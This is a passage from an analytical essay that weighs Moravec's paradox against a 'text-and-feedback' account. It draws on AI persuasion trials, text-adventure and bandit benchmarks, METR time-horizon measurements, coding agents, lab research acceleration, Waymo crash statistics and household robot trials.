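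The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across 15 conditions was 0.05. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The density of facts therefore explains how models change opinions but not how they get people to act.

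In the last of the 2026 experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. In all these trials the model only talked and the listener acted, so the results are evidence of verbal skill and not of agency.

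The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were paid to take part and did not know their partners. A trusted colleague might well persuade them better than any model, but these trials don't test the much older social skill of persuading people who already trust the speaker.

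### An adventure made of words

Zork is a text-only computer game from 1977. The game describes a place, the player types a command such as "go north", and the game describes the result. The aim is to explore an underground empire, collect its treasures and put them in a trophy case. Researchers can therefore use Zork to test how chatbots act while keeping to text, the medium in which chatbots do best.

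In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the game for 40 runs of up to 500 moves. The models had access to the full record of the current run. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of the 350 points, and the average score was below 10% of the total. Neither detailed instructions from the original manual nor a setting that gave the models more time to reason helped.

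The mistakes are more informative than the scores. The models' individual thoughts sounded sensible but did not form a sensible sequence. ChatGPT went back several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude left its lantern behind to mark a path through a maze, and later entered a dark area without a light. In another run, Claude dropped its treasures so that it could climb a narrow chimney to the trophy case. It arrived with nothing to put in the case, then went back down through a trap door that locked behind it.

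Gerrits included no human players, and Zork is hard for people too, so a score of 10% doesn't show that models fail at something people find easy. Gerrits also ran each setting only five times and gave examples of mistakes without counting them. Still, one of those mistakes was to keep checking an empty mailbox, which few adults would do.

Complete solutions to Zork have been on the internet for decades, and the models have probably read some of them. This is a problem for the part of the text-and-feedback account that concerns written records, since a walkthrough is little more than a list of the right commands. A defender of the account could reply that walkthroughs may be too rare in the training text for a model to remember them accurately, and that parts of the game are random, so a fixed list soon stops working. In its reasoning about the maze, Claude wrote that it had "a specific solution",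 but then tried directions one after another.

*TextQuests* (2025), a test built on 25 classic text adventures including Zork and its two sequels, helps to separate these possibilities. GPT-5 got about 38% of the way through the games on average without help, and about 70% when the prompt included the official hints. A model can therefore turn written advice into moves when the advice is in its prompt. The manual in Gerrits's experiment explained how to play but did not solve the puzzles, which may be why it made no difference. According to Hugging Face's introduction to the test, models still misremembered their own earlier actions and went in circles as the games grew longer.

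### Newer models and home-made games

The results on Zork improved little in the first months of 2026. *Agentic AI gets lost* reports that ChatGPT's agent mode scored at most 40 points in ten trials. Models had similar trouble in an evaluation on the website Affine Layer. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, played most convincingly there but did not return within 200 moves to the house where the game starts. Once the models ran into any problem, they seemed unable to recover.

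One programmer wrote a new text adventure, with ten rooms and three keys, so that models couldn't rely on existing walkthroughs. Its hardest puzzle is a crank that turns a room two rooms away, so the player has to look for the effect somewhere else. In June 2026, *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* reported that AI agents were still failing. In August, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* described the first complete solution, which took 76 moves, compared with 48 for a perfect game. Claude tested two wrong ideas about the crank before it noticed the passage that had opened.

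Claude used software that kept a map, a list of hypotheses and a record of causes and effects, and the programmer had adjusted this software the night before. One success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model. But the software supplied none of the solution. It stored what Claude had found out and made Claude state, before each move, what it hoped to learn.

Training also helps. *PriorZero* (2026) trained a language model on four text games, including the first Zork, using a second network's estimates of how promising each position was. The language model's own play improved over successive rounds of training, as the text-and-feedback account would predict for games with automatic scoring.

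### Knowing the right button

A simpler game allows researchers to compare what a model says it should do with what it does. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, the player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with different average payouts. Pressing the best button so far earns a reward now, while trying another may reveal a better one. A standard rule, known as UCB, gives every button a score and presses the highest:

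score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. After 20 presses, a button pressed ten times with an average payout of 0.5 scores about 1.27, and one pressed twice with an average of 0.3 scores about 2.03, so the rule selects the button pressed twice. A player following the rule would try any unpressed button before either of these.

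Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out a rule of this kind, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 presses. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Yet even with a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and the right button only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the first figure.)

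The difficulty of following a long plan can't explain this failure, because the model had just written the right answer. But the model pressed a button just by writing its name, so the fault may lie in the step from reasoning to conclusion, which could equally spoil an essay, rather than in the step from words to actions.

When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, the same model performed nearly as well as the UCB rule. Like GPT-5 with its hints, it made good use of information it was given but was much worse at finding information itself. In Erdil's password puzzle, by contrast, models searched when they should have stopped. In all these cases, the models were poor at judging what a search is worth, which any foraging animal needs to do.

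Reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Schmied and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 on the payouts, and both lost less to bad choices. The smaller of the two also tried more of the buttons, especially with an extra reward for each new one, but it still explored less than it should have. At tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Imitation worked even better on the bandit problem. After training on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, the model performed about as well as the rule.

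The evolutionary account can explain why an untrained model is bad at such an old kind of decision, but not why training on a good record of someone else's choices reduced the weakness so quickly. Both training results fit the text-and-feedback account. However, they come from small models, and the researchers showed the gap between reasoning and action in the largest version, which they did not train.

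### Is the divide about action or length?

Hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress even though it still had to choose every move, which suggests that models don't have trouble with action as such. Length can't be the only problem either, because Gemma went wrong immediately after a correct calculation. A long game does make things worse, since it contains more to remember and more chances to get stuck. But the failures in the games mostly involved gathering information or using the results of earlier moves, which are difficult even in a short task.

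The persuasion trials hardly tested either ability. Information about the listener added less than half a point, and a model could do well by supplying many relevant facts. Conversation was more effective than a single written message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. Replying to the listener may have helped, or the models may have had room for more facts. A persuader's earlier behaviour mattered for long only in the quiz, where Claude's lead shrank.

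None of these experiments compares a model's advice with its own actions on the same material. A researcher could have a model write advice for a Zork player and then play from the same position, for ten moves and for 300. If the model gave good advice but played the first ten moves badly, that would suggest a gap between speaking and acting. If it played badly only in the longer games, length would be the better explanation. Even a clear result would not carry over directly to jobs, where the rules change, colleagues interfere and nobody keeps a running score.

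Remembering from one attempt to the next is a harder test than remembering within a game. In July 2026, Epoch AI published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. A run normally consists of ten playthroughs, and the models can take notes to keep what they have learned when the software condenses their history. Epoch AI found little evidence that they improved with experience.

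## What agents achieve in tests and at work

The same generation of models that learned so little from repeated board games was doing long, difficult programming work by the same summer. In March 2025, METR had described agents much as Karpathy had a few months earlier. They seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step, and they could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Fifteen months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents did this where progress was easy to verify, such as in making a program run faster, and were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

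The order in which these abilities appeared is evidence about their cause. If persistence is an old animal ability that machines lack, as Erdil suggested of agency in general, machines should acquire it late and then improve at every kind of long task. If persistence instead comes from scored practice, it should appear first on tasks that a program can score and spread slowly to other work.

### From four minutes to half a day

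Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks. Within two years, the longest horizon measured for any model was about 12 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

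The horizon of the best models also began to grow faster. In METR's original data, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kinniment and colleagues, in their update of 20 November 2026, describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

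Even people who follow these figures closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, when the record horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. By March, Cotra had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the dataset had only 19 software engineering tasks that take people longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its enlarged collection and used estimates for the others. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways and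 found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

Part of the early acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. After March 2024 the best models crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for machines. This can't explain the later rise from two to 12 hours, because longer tasks in that range are harder for machines.

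Some of the most impressive results were on projects with unusually precise specifications. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser, agents that wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), and one that moved a large game to a new platform. Each project would take a person weeks or months. Cotra estimated that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such work, when the best figure on METR's ordinary tasks was 12 hours. METR gives a similar example from MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. Agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks, and they could always compare their version with the original.

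Models seem able to keep going for a long time when they can check their work as they go. Writing a compiler takes at least as much persistence as METR's other long tasks, so if models lacked persistence, a precise specification should not have helped them so much.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It found no comparable acceleration on a test in which models worked without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Laboratories had also deliberately worked on programming and mathematics, so the acceleration there could be due to easy checking, commercial interest or both.

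### Karpathy changes his mind about coding agents

In October 2025, Karpathy was still sceptical of agents. In the interview that Willison quotes, he told Patel that they "just don't work" and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. He was judging them against an employee or intern one might hire. They fell short partly because they could not use a computer well, and partly because they could not be relied on to remember what they were told.

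Four months later he wrote that programming had changed abruptly in December and that coding agents now "basically work". He acknowledged "a number of asterisks" but thought agents could handle large, long tasks well enough to disrupt the usual way of programming. In June, after the release of Claude Fable 5, he said working software "increasingly comes out on a tap".

These statements conflict less than they seem to. When the October interview appeared, Willison pointed out that Karpathy was talking about replacements for human workers, whereas coding agents that ran tools in a loop were already useful. In February, Karpathy was talking only about coding agents. He did not claim that a model could learn a job by doing it, and Epoch AI's board-game experiment suggests that models still had trouble learning this way in July 2026.

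The suddenness is harder to explain, since METR's measurements rose fairly steadily. Steady improvement may have reached the point where delegation becomes worthwhile. If every model's success curve had the steepness implied by the horizons of Opus 4.6 (β of about 0.6), GPT-5 would complete a programming task that takes a person two hours about 52% of the time, Opus 4.5 about 63% and Opus 4.6 about 75%. Failures would fall from nearly one in two to one in four within six months. A programmer who has to check and repair every second result may as well do the work herself, but one bad result in four may be tolerable.

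By April 2026, the best-known AI product for conversation could be weaker than the best one for carrying out tasks. Karpathy observed that OpenAI's voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while the company's most expensive coding model spent an hour coherently restructuring a large body of code. Willison explained that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. Someone who knew AI only from talking to it would have formed nearly the opposite impression to the one Karpathy had in 2024. The comparison shows how much the impression that AI argues well and acts poorly depends on which product a person has tried. It doesn't show that any one model acts better than it talks, because the two products used different models.

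### Designing tests and grading arguments

Automatically scored software tasks are a poor test of judgement, so Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, including some relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation must measure something that matters, resist cheating and give different results for different models. Its designer may not know whether it does any of this until someone runs it.

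Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also gives METR's milder assessment that models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Both statements could be true, because a design may be barely acceptable without being useful. The first statement alone would leave out the improvement over that year.

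In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR (2026) had already used similar material to test Opus 5.5 before its September release. One of the five tasks in that test was based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

By late 2026, a model could finish a software project lasting days and still be worse than a person at telling a good philosophical argument from a bad one. Grading an argument is purely verbal work, with no website to operate or long sequence of actions to keep in order, so the distinction between words and action does not explain this remaining weakness.

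This result is hard to explain with the evolutionary account. If Mercier and Sperber are right about the origin of reasoning, producing and evaluating arguments are about equally old abilities, so their age can't explain why models surpassed expert persuaders at producing arguments but trailed people at evaluating them. The result doesn't fit the popular version of the paradox either, because most people find it hard to assess a philosophical argument.

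Argument also separates the two conditions of the text-and-feedback account, plentiful text and clear feedback. Philosophers have published an enormous number of arguments, objections and replies, but few verdicts on them that everyone accepts. A company can find out within minutes whether an argument changed a listener's mind, while philosophers may disagree for centuries about whether it was sound. Models do well at persuasion, where feedback is quick, and less well at arguing soundly, where it isn't, although the written record covers both.

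The comparison with people also has a weakness, because philosophy has no answer key apart from the opinions of other philosophers. If the correct marks came from human experts, a human grader could score well partly by sharing their tastes and training. A model that disagreed with them would lose marks even where it had identified something they had missed. The same problem arises when METR researchers score test designs, though they at least know which tests they would use.

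According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. When a task is hard to score, it is hard to practise and progress on it is hard to measure, so models' judgement might improve a good deal before anyone could quantify the improvement.

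### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

Employees give agents messier work than METR does. METR notes that most jobs involve other people and measures of success that no program can calculate. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Similarly, in the Microsoft study of delegated document editing, most models were ready for long jobs only in Python.

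AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own staff. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", on how its researchers use coding agents and where the agents' performance remains uneven. According to Newsroom America, one of the report's main findings is that OpenAI's models do worse on the real tasks that employees assign than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection.

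In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses this report and the model card (technical documentation) for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack the best-known forecasts. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with the length expected from benchmarks. METR has not measured this length, called the horizon, for all the models, so the expected figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

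Naam also compares the best models from any developer as of 1 September 2026. Extrapolation gives these an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of its internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam blames selection bias in benchmarks. Their makers need tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work.

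The 12-minute figure covers whatever employees actually asked for. It does not contradict the claim about an intern that can do several days' work, because that claim is about well-defined tasks and does not imply success four times out of five.

The essay lists three objections from Naam's critics: ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of its competitors, and some of the tasks might be impossible. The first has some merit, since an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far longer than METR can measure reliably. Some of the gap may therefore be extrapolation error.

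The objection about impossible tasks could matter even more. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that has no fix, or to use a file it cannot open. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours when every task is possible. If 18% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the agent would have to complete about 97.6% of the possible ones (0.80/0.82) to succeed on 80% overall. On the same curve, its 80% horizon would fall from 3 hours to about 11 minutes. If 20% were impossible, no task would be short enough for it to reach 80%. The 18% is invented, but the calculation shows that an 80% horizon can fall sharply without any change in the agent's abilities.

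The two kinds of horizon may also measure task length differently. METR's times come from people who are new to a project, whereas a company's may come from experienced staff. If a task takes a newcomer three hours and an experienced researcher 45 minutes, an agent that completes it gets credit for a three-hour task when the newcomer's time is used, but only a 45-minute task when the researcher's is.

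For these reasons, the ratio of 33 probably exaggerates how much worse agents perform at work than in tests. The direction of the gap is harder to dispute, since OpenAI reports it too. But the gap gives little support to Moravec's paradox, because the tasks are parts of AI research, which few people find easy, and the agents did best on the most clearly defined of them.

### Faster research at Anthropic

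The suggestion that Anthropic is ahead rests on an investigation that METR published two weeks before Naam's essay. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the difference. If so, agents do a great deal of useful work in at least one company, whatever their horizon at 80% reliability. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

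Forum user Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold after July and the amount of code each person changed rose about eightfold. The number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 thinks this data should make people doubt the estimate for Anthropic, because the two companies' models are not very far apart. One explanation for the levelling off is that agents made code easier to produce but did not help people decide what was worth testing. Another is that the supply of computer chips limited the number of experiments. The charts alone don't show which is right.

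*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small experiment in which every participant worked on the same problem. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives a language model additional training, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, so the newer model alone made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment measured people working with AI, not agents working by themselves. Participants could also easily measure their progress by timing the script, so the gain might be much smaller for a researcher who first has to decide what to work on.

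### Why long tasks fail

There are several competing explanations for why agents still fail more often on longer tasks. The simplest, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the small risk of failing at each step adds up. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has a 90% chance of getting through ten steps and a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be 3.9 hours, but METR measured little more than one hour. The model fails more often on fairly short tasks, and succeeds more often on very long ones, than a constant risk would predict. GPT-5's results also depended heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length. Accumulating slips are surely part of the explanation, but much of the failure seems to come from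 particular tasks rather than from length itself.

Mistakes may also lead to further mistakes. A language model continues whatever text it is given, and after several hours of work that text contains the model's own errors. Most of its training probably consisted of shorter attempts, because they are easier to create and a company can run many more of them for the same money. The model would then have had little training on long records of its own half-successful work, or in recovering from the errors in them.

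Agents also manage time and effort poorly. They often misjudge how long they have been working, and they persist with a failing approach when they should try another. This matters little in a five-minute task, which an agent can do in one go, but it matters more in a task such as spending eight hours improving a machine-learning experiment, which requires deciding how long to spend on each idea.

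Longer tasks may also be harder because they require specialist know-how that practitioners seldom write down. This seems unlikely to explain many failures in METR's collection, since models know a lot about software, but it could matter more elsewhere. Longer tasks also tend to have vaguer goals and to need more taste. A one-minute programming task is usually a single function that either works or doesn't, while a month of programming may involve finding out what a customer wants and writing code that other people can maintain. METR's long tasks leave out most of this because a program has to score them, but an agent still needs some taste to design a large piece of software.

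Moravec's paradox would predict some of these failures better than others:

| Reason for failure | Moravec's paradox | Text-and-feedback account |
|---|---|---|
| Small risks add up | Not predicted: people also slip more often in longer work | Not predicted in particular |
| Mistakes breed mistakes | Partly: animals have to recover from failed attempts | Predicted, if training consists mostly of short attempts |
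| Poor use of time and effort | Predicted: any animal looking for food has to budget both | Predicted only where models have had little scored practice |
| Missing know-how | Not predicted: the skills are recent and people find them hard | Predicted, because the knowledge is tacit |
| Vague goals and the need for taste | Mostly not predicted: people find these hard too | Predicted, because feedback is slow or disputed |

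The strongest evidence for the paradox is that agents use time and effort poorly. This resembles the failures in the bandit problem and Erdil's password puzzle, and knowing when to give up is an ability that evolved long ago. But scored practice improved small models at the bandit problem, and newer agents do far better on long software tasks, so this weakness may not last where someone can provide such practice. Vague goals and the need for taste better match what the strongest agents of late 2026 still do badly. They explain the failures at designing evaluations, and would also explain the failures at grading arguments, where the length of the task hardly matters.

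Researchers could give agents the same month-long project twice, once with a complete specification and once with the few sentences a busy manager might write. If the agents failed only with the short version, persistence could not be the main problem. Cotra's contrast between compilers and ordinary software is the closest existing evidence, but those projects differ in more than how fully they are specified.

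Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are a separate kind of difficulty. Several people can't usefully share the repair of one small fault, because each step depends on the last. A month's work is easier to divide, and teams nearly always split a project of several years into parts. Agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore be able to work on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that their written plans don't capture. Dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that shared sense might itself take two months, and would require the kind of judgement at which agents are weakest.

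## Robots and driverless cars as a test of the original observation

Calling an office agent's failures Moravec's paradox makes sense only if machines still struggle with seeing and moving, as Moravec described. The block-handling robots of the 1970s certainly did. Since then, machines have learned some skills that evolved long ago quickly and others slowly, and the order in which they learned them is evidence about what causes the difficulty.

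### Naming what is in a photograph

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet competition. Programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, and could learn from about 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's first five guesses. The Toronto network was wrong on about 15% of the test images and the runner-up on about 26%. By 2015 the best networks were wrong less than 4% of the time. Karpathy was wrong on about 5% of a sample he tried himself.

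AI as Normal Technology points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind such networks in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They lacked labelled photographs and fast enough hardware. The Toronto group trained its network for about a week on two graphics processors, which together could perform some three trillion operations per second. That is about a third of what Moravec, in 1991, thought a whole brain would need. He had correctly blamed the poor state of computer vision partly on a shortage of computing power.

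His evolutionary account fits this result less well. Seeing is hundreds of millions of years older than talking, yet machines matched people on this test about seven years before they could hold a fluent conversation. A defender could reply that the test partly measured a recent skill, since its categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog and many human errors came from not knowing the breeds. Naming an object is also only part of seeing, and the best models of 2026 still did badly at matching photographed furniture parts to a manual. The text-and-feedback account explains the timing of the advance if labelled photographs count as records.

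### Waymo's record on city streets

A driverless car has to act on what it sees, and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. It now gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, against an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. That is 82% fewer. The size of the reduction varies a great deal with the type of crash:

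| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With no other vehicle or person | 72 | 2 |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

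Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, though Waymo's own count shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

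Waymo's cars could not have achieved this record without detecting pedestrians and cyclists very reliably. Unlike people, however, they use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The engineers thus made the perceptual problem easier than the one evolution solved. The cars also needed far more experience than people, most of whom learn to drive in well under a hundred hours. Moravec's observation therefore describes how hard it is to build such a skill better than it describes how well the finished machine performs.

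### Construction zones and police cars

The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. It began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. The following May it paused them nationwide after problems with construction zones, then gradually restored them from late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break to slow or hold back the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It again suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on surface streets.

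The traffic break looks like a failure of interpretation. A car that tries to go around a patrol car has presumably detected it but treated it as a slow vehicle, where a human driver would have recognised an order. The construction closures are harder to classify, because the cars may have missed the cones, or seen them without working out that the whole road ahead was closed. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can both detect such hazards and respond to them, so the regulator has not ruled out a perception problem.

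Neither explanation of Moravec's pattern easily accounts for these incidents. The evolutionary explanation fits trouble with surprises, since coping with them is an old animal skill, but it doesn't fit trouble with obeying a line of traffic cones, a convention newer than the car. On the text-and-feedback account, unusual situations are hard because few recordings of them exist and no company can learn by repeated trial and error around real road crews. That explanation seems better, although people usually cope with their first traffic break without having practised.

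People also still help with unusual cases. Reimer objects to the word "autonomous" because remote staff can step in when a car meets a problem. They could hardly react fast enough to prevent a collision at an intersection, so the low crash rate there must be due mostly to the car. But they do help keep the service as a whole running smoothly.

### Why hands are harder than wheels

Robots that travel are well ahead of robots that handle things. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found machines delivering food, hauling ore and inspecting undersea pipes commercially, while most tasks that involve assembling or handling objects remained in the laboratory. They attribute this to how much error the task tolerates. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass cannot. A travelling robot also has no contact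 forces to manage, and what it learns in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably.

This order doesn't fit the evolutionary account well. Animals have moved around for more than 500 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are perhaps 60 million years old. If older skills were harder to reproduce, travel should have come last. Wheels avoid many of the difficulties of animal movement, but legged machines have made progress too. Rivière and Denain mention a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that walked through snow at −47°C for several hours.

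### How robots learn to handle things

Most of the leading robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and put out movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. It starts from a model that pretraining on text and pictures has already taught to connect words with images. The engineers add a smaller network that produces a short run of movements at a time, then train the whole system, approximately, to maximise the average of

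log π(a<sub>t</sub>, …, a<sub>t+H</sub> | o, c)

Here o stands for the recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, c for the instruction and any other context, and a<sub>t</sub>, …, a<sub>t+H</sub> for the movements that followed in the recording. The symbol π is the probability the model gives to those movements. The objective is much the same as in pretraining a language model, with movements in place of words.

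In many of the recordings, a person steers the robot by remote control. Others are videos of people doing chores, or the robot's own attempts, including failures. A model that simply imitated all of these would mix good technique with bad, so Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask for fast, top-quality, error-free movement.

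Words alone did not specify the goal well. Ai and colleagues give the example of what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like, which Polanyi would have recognised as tacit knowledge. They added a second model that generates a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, which the robot then tries to match. With these additions, π0.7 could fold a shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at steering that robot.

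Simulation lets robots get practice that would take too long or break too much in reality. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, trained the lowest layer of its control system entirely in simulation. The company ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their conditions so that the skill would transfer to a real robot.

### Success rates in unfamiliar rooms

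Robots are very reliable in surroundings arranged for them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems for picking and moving goods succeed more than 99% of the time. One company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% were good enough. Homes are much less predictable, and until 2026 few developers had measured how well their robots worked in unfamiliar ones.

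In September Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of trials of tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robot had trained on all three chores elsewhere, but had not seen these homes or objects before.

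*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports somewhat better results on a different set of chores for a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The largest version succeeded 79% of the time at storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa, again with familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms. New combinations of skills were much harder. In a simulated kitchen, the model succeeded 32% of the time on multi-step tasks that were not in its training, compared with 15% for the best earlier system.

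These figures are much higher than any Moravec could have reported in 1988, but a household could not rely on a robot that fails to make the bed one day in every two or three. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. The sensorimotor half of the paradox still holds for handling objects in ordinary homes.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) found nearly the opposite weakness in π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. When asked to put a named object in a basket or on a plate, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. It failed all 20 when the request described the object indirectly, as an ingredient of ratatouille or the thing that controls a cursor, and all 20 when it had to pick out, say, the smallest object. Two other systems succeeded at least 90% of the time on both kinds of request. π0.5 could handle the objects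 well enough, but it lacked the kind of knowledge that any chatbot has.

### Half a billion hours of reading

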